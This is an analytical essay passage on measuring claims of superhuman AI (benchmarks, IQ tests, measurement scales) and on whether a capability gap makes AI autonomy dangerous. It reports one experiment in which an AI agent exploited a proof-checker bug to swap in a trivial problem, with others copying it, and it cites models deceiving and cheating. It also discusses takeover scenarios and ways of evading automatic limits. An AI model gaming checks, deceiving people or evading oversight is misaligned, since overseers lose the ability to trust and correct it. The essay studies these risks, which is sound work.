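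Counting actions also leaves out thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves made in the environment affect the score, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The human testers had to stop after 30 minutes, and their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is therefore good evidence that it can learn a new game in as few moves as a capable person, but no evidence that it learns as quickly.

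### Doctors without colleagues or search engines

In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) that an AI system diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. The researchers turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers, and another decides whether the diagnosis is right.

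The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. On the 56 most recent cases, they got 19.9% right on average, and the best doctor got 41%. OpenAI's o3 got 78.6% right without special preparation. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had the model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. Its most accurate form got 85.5% right.

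The doctors worked under more restrictive conditions than they would in a hospital. They were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues sensibly banned these because the cases and their answers are online, but the ban also removed the guidelines and reference works that doctors rely on. The AI models didn't have this handicap, because much of the medical literature was probably in their training data.

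MAI-DxO also imitated a team, while each doctor worked alone. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital, but leave the question open. The choice matters a lot here, because specialists who could consult each other would surely have scored above 19.9%. The study has no data on whether they would have reached 80%.

The doctors may also have hurried. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each, far less than a hospital team would spend on a patient this puzzling.

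Some other possible explanations for the gap are weaker. The AI systems did better on the 56 cases the doctors attempted than on the rest, so basing their headline scores on all 304 cases didn't inflate their lead. Most of those 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't account for the result. There is also little sign that the AI judge favoured Microsoft's system, although both used o3. When doctors at Microsoft regraded a sample, they disagreed with the judge only five times, and in four of those it had been too strict.

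The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The journal picks difficult, instructive cases, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. A system that suspects a rare disease in everyone would do well on such cases but cause a great deal of harm in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues say that they could not measure false alarms, and they describe their human baseline as a first approximation. The study shows that AI models can beat unaided generalists by a wide margin on unusually hard cases, but not that they are four times as good as doctors at diagnosis.

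### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. A fluent speaker who is tired makes grammatical mistakes but still knows the language. The psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, because a difference in scores may come from the conditions of the test.

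The doctors' score of 19.9% clearly understates their competence. AI systems can underperform for similar reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on an ARC-AGI-3 environment that it could almost master with help, so the zero didn't prove that it lacked the ability entirely.

Performance can also overstate competence, usually because a system has encountered something very similar to the test before. While testing Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta, although nobody had given it that code or named the benchmark. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, perhaps including artificial puzzles made to resemble the real ones, which would mean that its score partly reflected practice.

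Before accepting that a result is "superhuman", a reader can ask:

- How many people took part, and are they the people the claim is about?
- Did they have the tools, colleagues and time that they would have at work?
- Did they have a reason to try hard?
- Did failures count in the same way for people and for the AI system?
- Had the AI system, or whoever built its scaffold, seen similar tasks before?
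- Were the tasks typical of the work, or did someone choose them for being difficult?
- How far could the human score move if different people took the test?

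## Can the gap be expressed as one number?

Nobody has a working scale on which "10,000 times smarter" would mean anything. Such a scale would have to measure a single quantity that people and AI systems both have, with a zero that means none of it and units that stay the same size throughout. Time meets these conditions, which is why GPT-5 can be 90 times as fast as a professional. Existing measures of intelligence do not meet them, and the one definition that comes close cannot be computed.

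### Ranks, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by the arithmetic they permit. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as when runners place first, second and third whether they finish a second or a minute apart. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but zero is set by convention. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be called a multiple of another.

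Temperature shows the difference between the last two. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Of the three scales, only Kelvin starts where there is no heat left to remove, and in Kelvin the temperatures are 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.035.

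Test scores are good evidence of which pupil is better at maths, but they don't reliably show by how much. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that getting six answers right rather than four doesn't make one pupil 50% better at maths than another, though the scores look like a ratio scale. An easier test might have given them ten and nine, and a harder one two and zero.

Games are a partial exception. The Elo formula gives a top chess program odds of 75 to 1 against Magnus Carlsen, and this is a genuine ratio because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. Lewis doubts that this works outside games. A model that beats another at programming contests 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't 1,000 times better at programming, because most programming isn't a contest.

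### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score states where someone stands within a population. Traditionally, test developers rank the people in a large sample and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. Someone *z* standard deviations above average then has an IQ of

100 + 15*z*

Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 by convention, so a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the average intelligence. If they had chosen 0, no other score could be expressed as a multiple of the average. Test developers also chose to fit the scores to a bell curve, which makes the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 equal. Nobody has found a way to check whether those steps represent the same amount of intelligence.

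An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average, or about one person in 76 billion. That is more than nine times the number of people alive, so no sample of people would be large enough to calibrate a test at that level. The IQ of 10,000 that Masayoshi Son forecast would correspond to one person in a number about 94,600 digits long. "1,000 times the average IQ" would be an IQ of 100,000, which is even further from describing any person or test result.

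### IQ tests for AI models

Many headlines about the IQ of AI models come from TrackingAI, a website that gives models the online puzzles of Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual patterns to complete in 25 minutes and gives scores only from 85 to 145. Mensa Norway warns that it is no substitute for a professional test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported in April 2026 that TrackingAI had put that model at 150, so TrackingAI presumably uses its own conversion. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026), another ranking from TrackingAI's data, shows two models tied at 145, the test's maximum, so the test can't show which of them is better.

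The same model can get very different scores on different versions of an IQ test. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* also reported that o3 scored 116 on a second test, which TrackingAI keeps off the internet. On the bell curve, about one person in 120 scores 136 or more, and one in seven scores 116 or more. Practice on published puzzles could explain the difference, but the private test is also harder.

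TrackingAI shows the puzzles as pictures to some versions of a model and describes them in words to others. Money.bg (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with pictures and 73 with descriptions. Only about one person in 740 scores above 145, while 96% of people score above 73. The 73 is doubtful, since the same article also attributes it to GPT-5.5 Pro, and a technical fault could produce a score that low. But Claude Opus 4.6 also had a large gap, in the opposite direction, scoring 130 with descriptions and less than 100 with pictures.

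Warne (2025), writing for a site that sells an IQ test for people, argues that giving a machine an IQ "has no scientific basis" because the tests depend on how human minds work. *Debunking LLM "IQ Test" Results*, written by a psychologist in 2023, notes more specifically that the questions assume a human working memory and no previous exposure to them. For example, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once is informative because most people manage only about seven. A language model can look back at every digit in its input, so its success shows very little.

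People's IQ scores are useful because they predict other things, such as how well someone does at school or work, but a model's score may not. AI IQ, a website described in VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), estimates models' IQs from 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, using conversion curves that its creator adjusted by hand. In May 2026 it put GPT-5.5 near 136. A person with that IQ would be expected to do well on ActiveVision's picture questions, which people find easy, but GPT-5.5 failed most of them.

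### Definitions that leave people out

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to measure intelligence in any agent, human or not. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly and the agent earns a reward whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

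Their measure adds up the agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

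In theory this is a ratio scale, because an agent that never earns any reward scores zero. It also has a maximum, because the weights add up to no more than 1. If a person scored 0.01, no agent could be more than 100 times as intelligent as that person by this measure. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat machine intelligence as a continuum that ends in an ideal agent they call Universal AI.

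Nobody can calculate the score, though. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K itself is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest one requires knowing what every shorter program does, and there is no general method for finding out which of those will run forever. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can approach the true value but never finish. Their practical version tests agents on a random sample of environments.

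The ratios would also depend on the programming language used to measure K. A language that describes one environment in ten fewer bits gives it 1,024 times the weight, which could favour one agent over another. Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems right for comparisons with people. Simulating a hospital would take a very long program, so success there would add almost nothing to the score, while guessing coin tosses would count for a lot.

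Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues also start from the length of programs, but they have built a test that models can take. It covers abstraction, prediction and working backwards from data to the rule that produced it. Zenil explains in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that he regards compression as the essence of science, because a short law replaces a long table of observations. Describing 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 as "the square numbers" compresses the list, unlike copying it out, and lets you continue it forever. In Zenil's view, a superintelligence would flawlessly predict everything except truly random data, which can't be predicted because it has no shorter description.

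Zenil's team found that some newer language models did worse on his test than their predecessors. Zenil thinks this is because developers optimise models for human-style tests at the expense of deeper abilities. It could equally mean that the test measures something narrow, since models have meanwhile progressed from contest problems to open problems in mathematics. Zenil credits that progress partly to symbolic software connected to the language models. His test and the usual benchmarks rank models differently, and a shared ratio scale would require at least an agreed ranking.

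### What Epoch's points mean

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once. Researchers can still compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks.

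Adding the same amount to every C and D does not change the predictions, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of an old language benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and 1.97. The published index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's lead is therefore 46% or 35% on the first scale and 15% on the second, but none of these percentages is meaningful. Epoch AI warns that absolute values are meaningless.

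In theory, going from 100 to 110 on Epoch AI's index should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Epoch gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, 144.6 points and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, 158.6. When Epoch launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The 14-point gain could therefore be reported as a 10% rise in score or a roughly sevenfold rise in time horizon.

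Lewis doubts that even the differences are real. The equation itself makes the step from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to the step from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves would fit the data about as well but change the relative sizes of these steps. He also suspects that some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 came from the many benchmarks introduced that year, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest.

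Treating the time horizon as the true scale also has odd consequences. It rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, so by that measure one update was a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend, but he finds similar jumps elsewhere on the curve.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would increase 10,000-fold in four years. They think it is impossible to say for certain whether capabilities will grow in proportion to computing power or only by a fixed step for each tenfold increase, so this wouldn't mean AI was "10,000 times smarter" either.

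### One person in 10,000

A factor of 10,000 does have a clear meaning if it describes how rare an ability is. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to rate tasks by the share of the world's population that would succeed at them. If that share is *p*, the level of the task is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the logarithm. With B = 10, everyone can do a level 0 task, one person in ten a level 1 task and one in a hundred a level 2 task. Level 4 is a task that one person in 10,000 can do.

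An AI system that reaches level 4 can therefore do what one person in 10,000 can do, but that doesn't make it 10,000 times as intelligent as the average person. Fewer than one person in a million can run 100 metres in ten seconds, for example, but someone who takes 20 seconds is still half as fast. A rare ability may not even be difficult. About 1.1 million people speak Estonian, so understanding a simple Estonian sentence is a level 3.9 task, even though any Estonian five-year-old can do it.

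Romero and colleagues call their levels a ratio scale, and level 0 is a natural starting point. But the levels are logarithmic, so doubling the level from 2 to 4 squares the underlying quantity, from 100 to 10,000.

The scale also runs out of people. There are about 8 billion, so the hardest task that exactly one living person can do has a level of

−log₁₀(1/8,000,000,000) = 9.9

If nobody can do a task, *p* is zero and the formula gives no finite level, so it can't distinguish a problem slightly beyond the best mathematician from one far beyond everyone. It also can't assign a level to tasks that take a whole organisation, such as building a jet engine.

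The practical limit is much lower, because finding one person who can do a level 5 task takes a sample of about 100,000 people. The data came from two international school assessments, a set of public reasoning tests, a British health study and a test designed for language models. The health study's reasoning test had 168,415 participants, so it could have measured up to about level 5.2 if its questions had been hard enough.

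To calibrate the scales, Romero and colleagues had a language model rate what each question demands in 18 respects, such as attention or knowledge, on levels from 0 to 5. They then compared these ratings with estimates of how many people in the world would answer correctly. If each step up the ratings cut the share of successful people to a tenth, the base would be 10. For most abilities it was not:

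| Ability | Calibrated base | Level 4 means one person in | Level that only one living person reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much material a task involves) | 32 | 1,000,000 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 84,000 | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption* | 10 | 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 2,000 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 680 | 14.0 |
| Comprehension | about 1 | 1 | none |

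Before calibration, a "level 4" in volume was about 1,500 times as rare as a "level 4" in knowledge. For comprehension, higher-rated questions were hardly any harder for people, so its levels don't measure rarity. In social reasoning, the questions that were supposed to be harder came out slightly easier, probably because there were too few of them.

The weakest part of the method is the estimate for the whole world, since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used language models to make the estimate instead. In one prompt, the researchers described a question about a man's walking speed that 19% of 15-year-olds in an international assessment got right. They then asked what percentage of all people would get it right, considering age, health, access to education and how much adults forget after school. Because "all people" includes babies and people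 with dementia, this standard is easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults.

The researchers checked the method by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to estimate the result of the full sample. On the public reasoning tests, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On one of the school assessments, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so by that measure the models' adjustments made the estimates less accurate. The errors also grew with cultural distance, which is worrying for an estimate that has to cover everyone.

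Even the smaller error would be serious for rare abilities. An estimate that is 3 percentage points too high lowers the level from 0.30 to 0.28 if the true share is 50%, but from 4 to about 1.5 if the true share is one in 10,000. The check covered questions that many people can answer, so it gives little evidence about how large the errors are at the rare end of the scale, where claims of superhuman ability fall.

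### One dimension or many

Romero and colleagues keep their 18 scales separate and describe each AI system by a profile. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a more general case for this in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person. He also knows of no evidence for ranking a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence.

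An AI system that did every task at least as well as people, and some of them better, would be smarter however the tasks were weighted. Today's systems do some tasks worse than people, so the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose an AI system scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in vision, and a person scores 30 and 95. With equal weights, the person leads by 62.5 to 50. If mathematics counts for 80%, the AI system leads by 74 to 43.

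The best reply to Kevin Kelly is that scores on different tests tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. AI models show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number, which explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some specialisation remained. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

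Researchers disagree about how many dimensions are needed to describe AI models' abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which models researchers test. The disagreement matters little for ranking models, because one number captures much of the difference between them.

Lewis thinks that a general factor works among people because human brains resemble one another, and among language models for the same reason. The pattern is much weaker across the two groups. A person who can do research mathematics can almost always count the coffee mugs in a picture, but a model that can do research mathematics may not be able to. A number that summarises differences among models fairly well may therefore be a poor measure of the gap between models and people. Even a perfect general factor would only rank minds,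 because correlations between tests provide no zero point.

*AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing samples of different models' work side by side, instead of reducing everything to a number. It also suggests looking at how widely people use AI and what they will pay for it. This data arrives more slowly and is harder to collect than benchmark scores, but prices and user counts have a true zero.

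## Why would a capability gap make autonomy dangerous?

A capability gap does not make a system dangerous by itself. The best chess programs beat everyone alive, and grandmasters often can't explain why a program prefers one move to another. Still, nobody worries about what a chess program will do next, because it can't affect anything except the game. To conclude that AI systems would be dangerous if they acted on their own, someone has to make four separate claims:

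1. The system outperforms the people who oversee it.
2. They therefore can't check its work or stop it in time.
3. Its aims or its errors depart from what they want.
4. It has the access it needs to do harm, for example to bank accounts, servers or laboratory equipment.

Measurements of AI ability are direct evidence only for the claim that AI systems exceed people, and only if they cover the right skills. Being better than people at number theory doesn't help a system deceive an auditor. The measurements are also partial evidence that oversight will fail, since faster and more complicated work is usually harder to check. They provide no evidence about a system's aims, which are a matter of propensity, or about its access, which depends at first on what the operator allows.

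Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks an AI system is 90% likely to be superior to humans, and that oversight would then have a 50% chance of failing. They put the chance of harmful aims or errors at 10% and the chance of sufficient access at 20%. The probability of all four is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.9%. If new benchmark results made superiority certain, the total would rise only to 1%. If the operator instead gave the system full access, it would rise to 4.5%.

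Public forecasts often assume some of the four claims. Max Tegmark told CBS News that the probability of losing control in the next few decades is "way above 50%", assuming a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. Such a race would give the machines both superiority and access.

The calculation above treats access as fixed, but a capable enough system might obtain access that nobody gave it. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how easily a system could use its abilities to gain power.

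### Why people might lose

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity very easily. Chapter 6 of their book, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer, among other questions listed in the online *Resources for Chapter 6*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that being much better than people in only one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage, because small advantages compound. For example, a group whose technology improves 5% a year faster than its rival's is more than 11 times as advanced after 50 years (1.05⁵⁰). If both sides progressed ten times as fast, the group would gain that lead in five years.

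Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated much larger societies without having different brains. The example is less clear-cut than it sounds, because Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies, after a smallpox epidemic had killed many of its defenders. But his alliances also support the argument, because he arrived with a few hundred men and gained an army through persuasion and diplomacy.

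Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat Magnus Carlsen without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, the argument that a capability gap makes autonomy dangerous doesn't depend on a detailed story of how people would lose. However, both players in chess start with the same pieces. If the program started without its queen and both rooks, Carlsen would win, however much better the program's moves were. An AI system that starts with no money, equipment or legal authority may be in a similar position.

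The Go program KataGo lost to much weaker opponents who had found its blind spot. This is somewhat reassuring, but those opponents could practise against copies of KataGo as often as they liked, while people in a real conflict with an AI system might not get a second try.

Amodei bases his version on numbers and speed as well as ability. He asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when a "country of geniuses" appears, with 50 million inhabitants who each take ten cognitive actions for every human one. That speed makes them equivalent to 500 million people. If they also work around the clock, 8,760 hours a year instead of about 2,000, they do the work of roughly 2.2 billion full-time workers, assuming they never have to wait for anything. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

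He considers AI systems' lack of bodies the best counterargument, but not a strong one. They could take over self-driving cars and other existing robots, or design new ones. They might not even need robots, since people already do a lot for people they have never met.

AI systems may not need to be geniuses to be dangerous. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. If so, comparing one copy with one person is a poor measure of the danger, because the advantage would come from the systems' combined numbers and resources.

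Amodei says the key question is whether AI systems would choose to cause harm. He rejects the view that training them to follow instructions guarantees they won't go wrong, since training is unpredictable and models have already deceived people and cheated. He also rejects the view that they will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a model trained on many tasks will learn to pursue it. Amodei replies that this assumes a model with a single, coherent goal, while real models pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text.

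His own, more modest worry is that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours could be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might decide that it is in a video game and wins by eliminating all the other players. A model's benchmark scores don't make this more or less likely, but greater ability could make the consequences worse, because a more capable agent can stick to a goal through a long task even when the goal is bad. Ordinary mistakes, though, should become rarer as systems improve.

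### Capability and power

In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think comparing AI and human intelligence is misleading. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, and argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. Kapoor adds, in a podcast summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, that people and institutions have to make choices before even a capable system has power in the real world.

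They also argue that an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, because human ability comes largely from tools, including AI. A system acting on its own would face people who have good AI systems, so a test against unaided people overstates its advantage.

Radiology is one example of ability that did not turn into control. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that radiology jobs are still projected to grow for decades. He sees no sign that this is because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. The example shows that employers don't hand a job to a machine as soon as it does the main task well. It is weaker evidence about systems that try to gain influence, because radiology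 software doesn't try to.

The strongest reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that the most aggressive users of AI will determine how fast it spreads, and that the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If so, cautious hospitals would matter very little. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor counter such figures with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

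The two surveys seem to count different things, and neither settles the argument. Average use matters a lot for the economy, but a catastrophe may only require one organisation to hand over too much control to AI, as the AI Futures Project rightly argues. But an organisation can only hand over what it controls, so a reckless software company is much less dangerous than a reckless army.

Slow institutions could also add to the danger. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force societies to deal with major problems much faster than their institutions were designed to. A five-year wait for a new law may delay the use of AI in hospitals, but it would equally delay restrictions on AI.

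### Tasks where people may be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that AI may have little room to surpass people at many important tasks. Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, so a computer can go far beyond them. He says the limit in writing is in the task itself, and in medical research it is what anyone knows so far.

He and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect both tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that even the best forecaster or persuader can't eliminate.

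The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should be at the human level. Since the 1980s, forecasters have several times surpassed what people considered the best possible forecasting, first when the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters and later through better ways of combining forecasts. Evolution also did not select people for their forecasting scores. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they never meant a biological limit. Better data and training can improve forecasts by both people and AI systems, but they think expert teams with simple tools can already extract almost everything the data contains.

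The Brier score shows why this is hard to settle. If an event has a true probability *p*, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *p*)

The superforecasters' score of 0.081 would be about the best possible if every question had an outcome that was 91% likely, because 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.082. If those outcomes were 99% likely, a perfect forecaster would score 0.01, far better than the superforecasters. Nobody knows the true probabilities. If AI systems matched superforecasters, that would be compatible with both positions, but a clear and lasting lead over well-equipped human teams would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's.

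*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence are exaggerated. According to the paper, more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, theorem proving and coding, but should help much less where the world is unpredictable. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring, because breaking into computer systems is largely a coding problem. An AI system could be no better than people at predicting elections and still be much better at finding security flaws in vote-counting software.

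The same work predicts diminishing returns now that AI has absorbed most written human knowledge. That argument, made this summer, looks weaker after the autumn's mathematical proofs, which went well beyond the existing literature.

### Frictions and slow experiments

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list seven things that could slow the move from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- developers may run out of good training data;
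- money, chips or energy may run short;
- neural networks may turn out to be insufficient;
- research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out;
- AI may be unable to form concepts that people don't already have;
- nobody may be able to evaluate superhuman work well enough to improve it;
- governments or the public may deliberately slow development.

They also suggest ways around most of these frictions. For example, they cite an estimate that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. But if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the same budget could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. They consider the importance of each friction an open question.

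These frictions affect how soon a large gap appears and how large it gets. They don't make it safer to give a superhuman system access once it exists, although slower progress would leave more time to prepare.

Physical experiments are different because they would slow down even a system that was already superhuman. Thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction, and Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate new organisms or the weather precisely for long. In the earlier engine example, such delays limited the speedup to a factor of about 60.

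In another part of their online supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds running 10,000 times as fast as ours would notice that experiments were slowing them down and work on that problem. They might engineer bacteria that respond to radio signals, to control an experiment without waiting for a person to walk across the laboratory. Or they might skip a test by building a device that would work if any of their ten best guesses were right.

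The first idea would save a lot of time in some fields, but the second quickly becomes impractical. If a device depends on three separate unknowns with ten plausible answers each, it has to work in 1,000 combinations. With six unknowns, it has to work in a million. So experiments would probably delay new weapons or factories, though it is hard to estimate by how much. They would hardly delay an attack that used only existing computers and willing people.

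Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. Even then, they don't expect better designs to overcome limits outside the systems.

### Speed without wisdom

A system can outpace its overseers without being wiser. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, treats changes in speed separately from changes in scale, scope and sophistication. He says the problem with AIs trading stocks is that they are faster than people, not that they are better.

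Even ordinary trading software, with no real AI, can do serious damage before people stop it. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, later found that someone had failed to copy new software to one of the firm's eight order-routing servers, and incoming orders activated old code still on it. The old code no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

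That is about 1,500 trades a second and an average loss of $10 million a minute. Even if the staff had found the fault in five minutes, the firm would have lost around $50 million. One attempted fix made things worse. The staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

The program was a terrible trader and had no aims that conflicted with its owner's. It had an error, access to the market and enough speed to do the damage before anyone understood it. The harm done before people can stop a system is roughly

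harm per minute × minutes until someone stops it

and intelligence doesn't appear in the formula. A system that acts ten times as fast does ten times the damage in the same reaction time. If the people in charge need an hour to meet and decide, a system working at ten times human speed gets ten hours of work done in the meantime. At 10,000 times human speed, it would get more than a year.

Automatic limits help because they work at the same speed as the software. The regulator criticised Knight for not having a rule that blocked new orders once the firm's total position passed a set amount. Such a rule works without any analysis of the trading strategy. But it only prevents harm that someone has anticipated and can express as a number, and a system trying to evade it could look for harmful actions that stay under the limit.

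### When checking is easier than doing

People can safely use work they could never have done themselves, as long as they can check it. Finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, an AI system or a lucky guess.

Lean does the same for proofs, which is why people can trust the Riemann proof without understanding it or trusting Claude. People can therefore successfully oversee an AI that is more capable than they are, at least when the question is whether a theorem is true.

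People have to trust the checker itself as well as the formal statement. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and later staged a boycott. Checking a proof also doesn't determine what people should do with the result. For example, a correct method for breaking the encryption that banks use would pass every check.

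Advice on policy is much harder to check. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to abolish a housing subsidy, and the system predicts that rents will fall by 4% over five years. Officials can check its sources and arithmetic, but to test the prediction they have to abolish the subsidy and wait. Even then, they won't know what rents would have been if they had kept the subsidy. They also have to decide whether lower rents are worth the harm to people who lose the subsidy, and they can't settle that by measurement.

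| Work | What people can check cheaply | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | whether every step follows | a wrong formal statement or a faulty checker |
| Software | whether it passes the tests | a flaw that nobody wrote a test for |
| A professional report | sources, sums and obvious gaps | an important fact that it leaves out |
| Policy advice | sources and arithmetic | whether the prediction is right and the aim is a good one |

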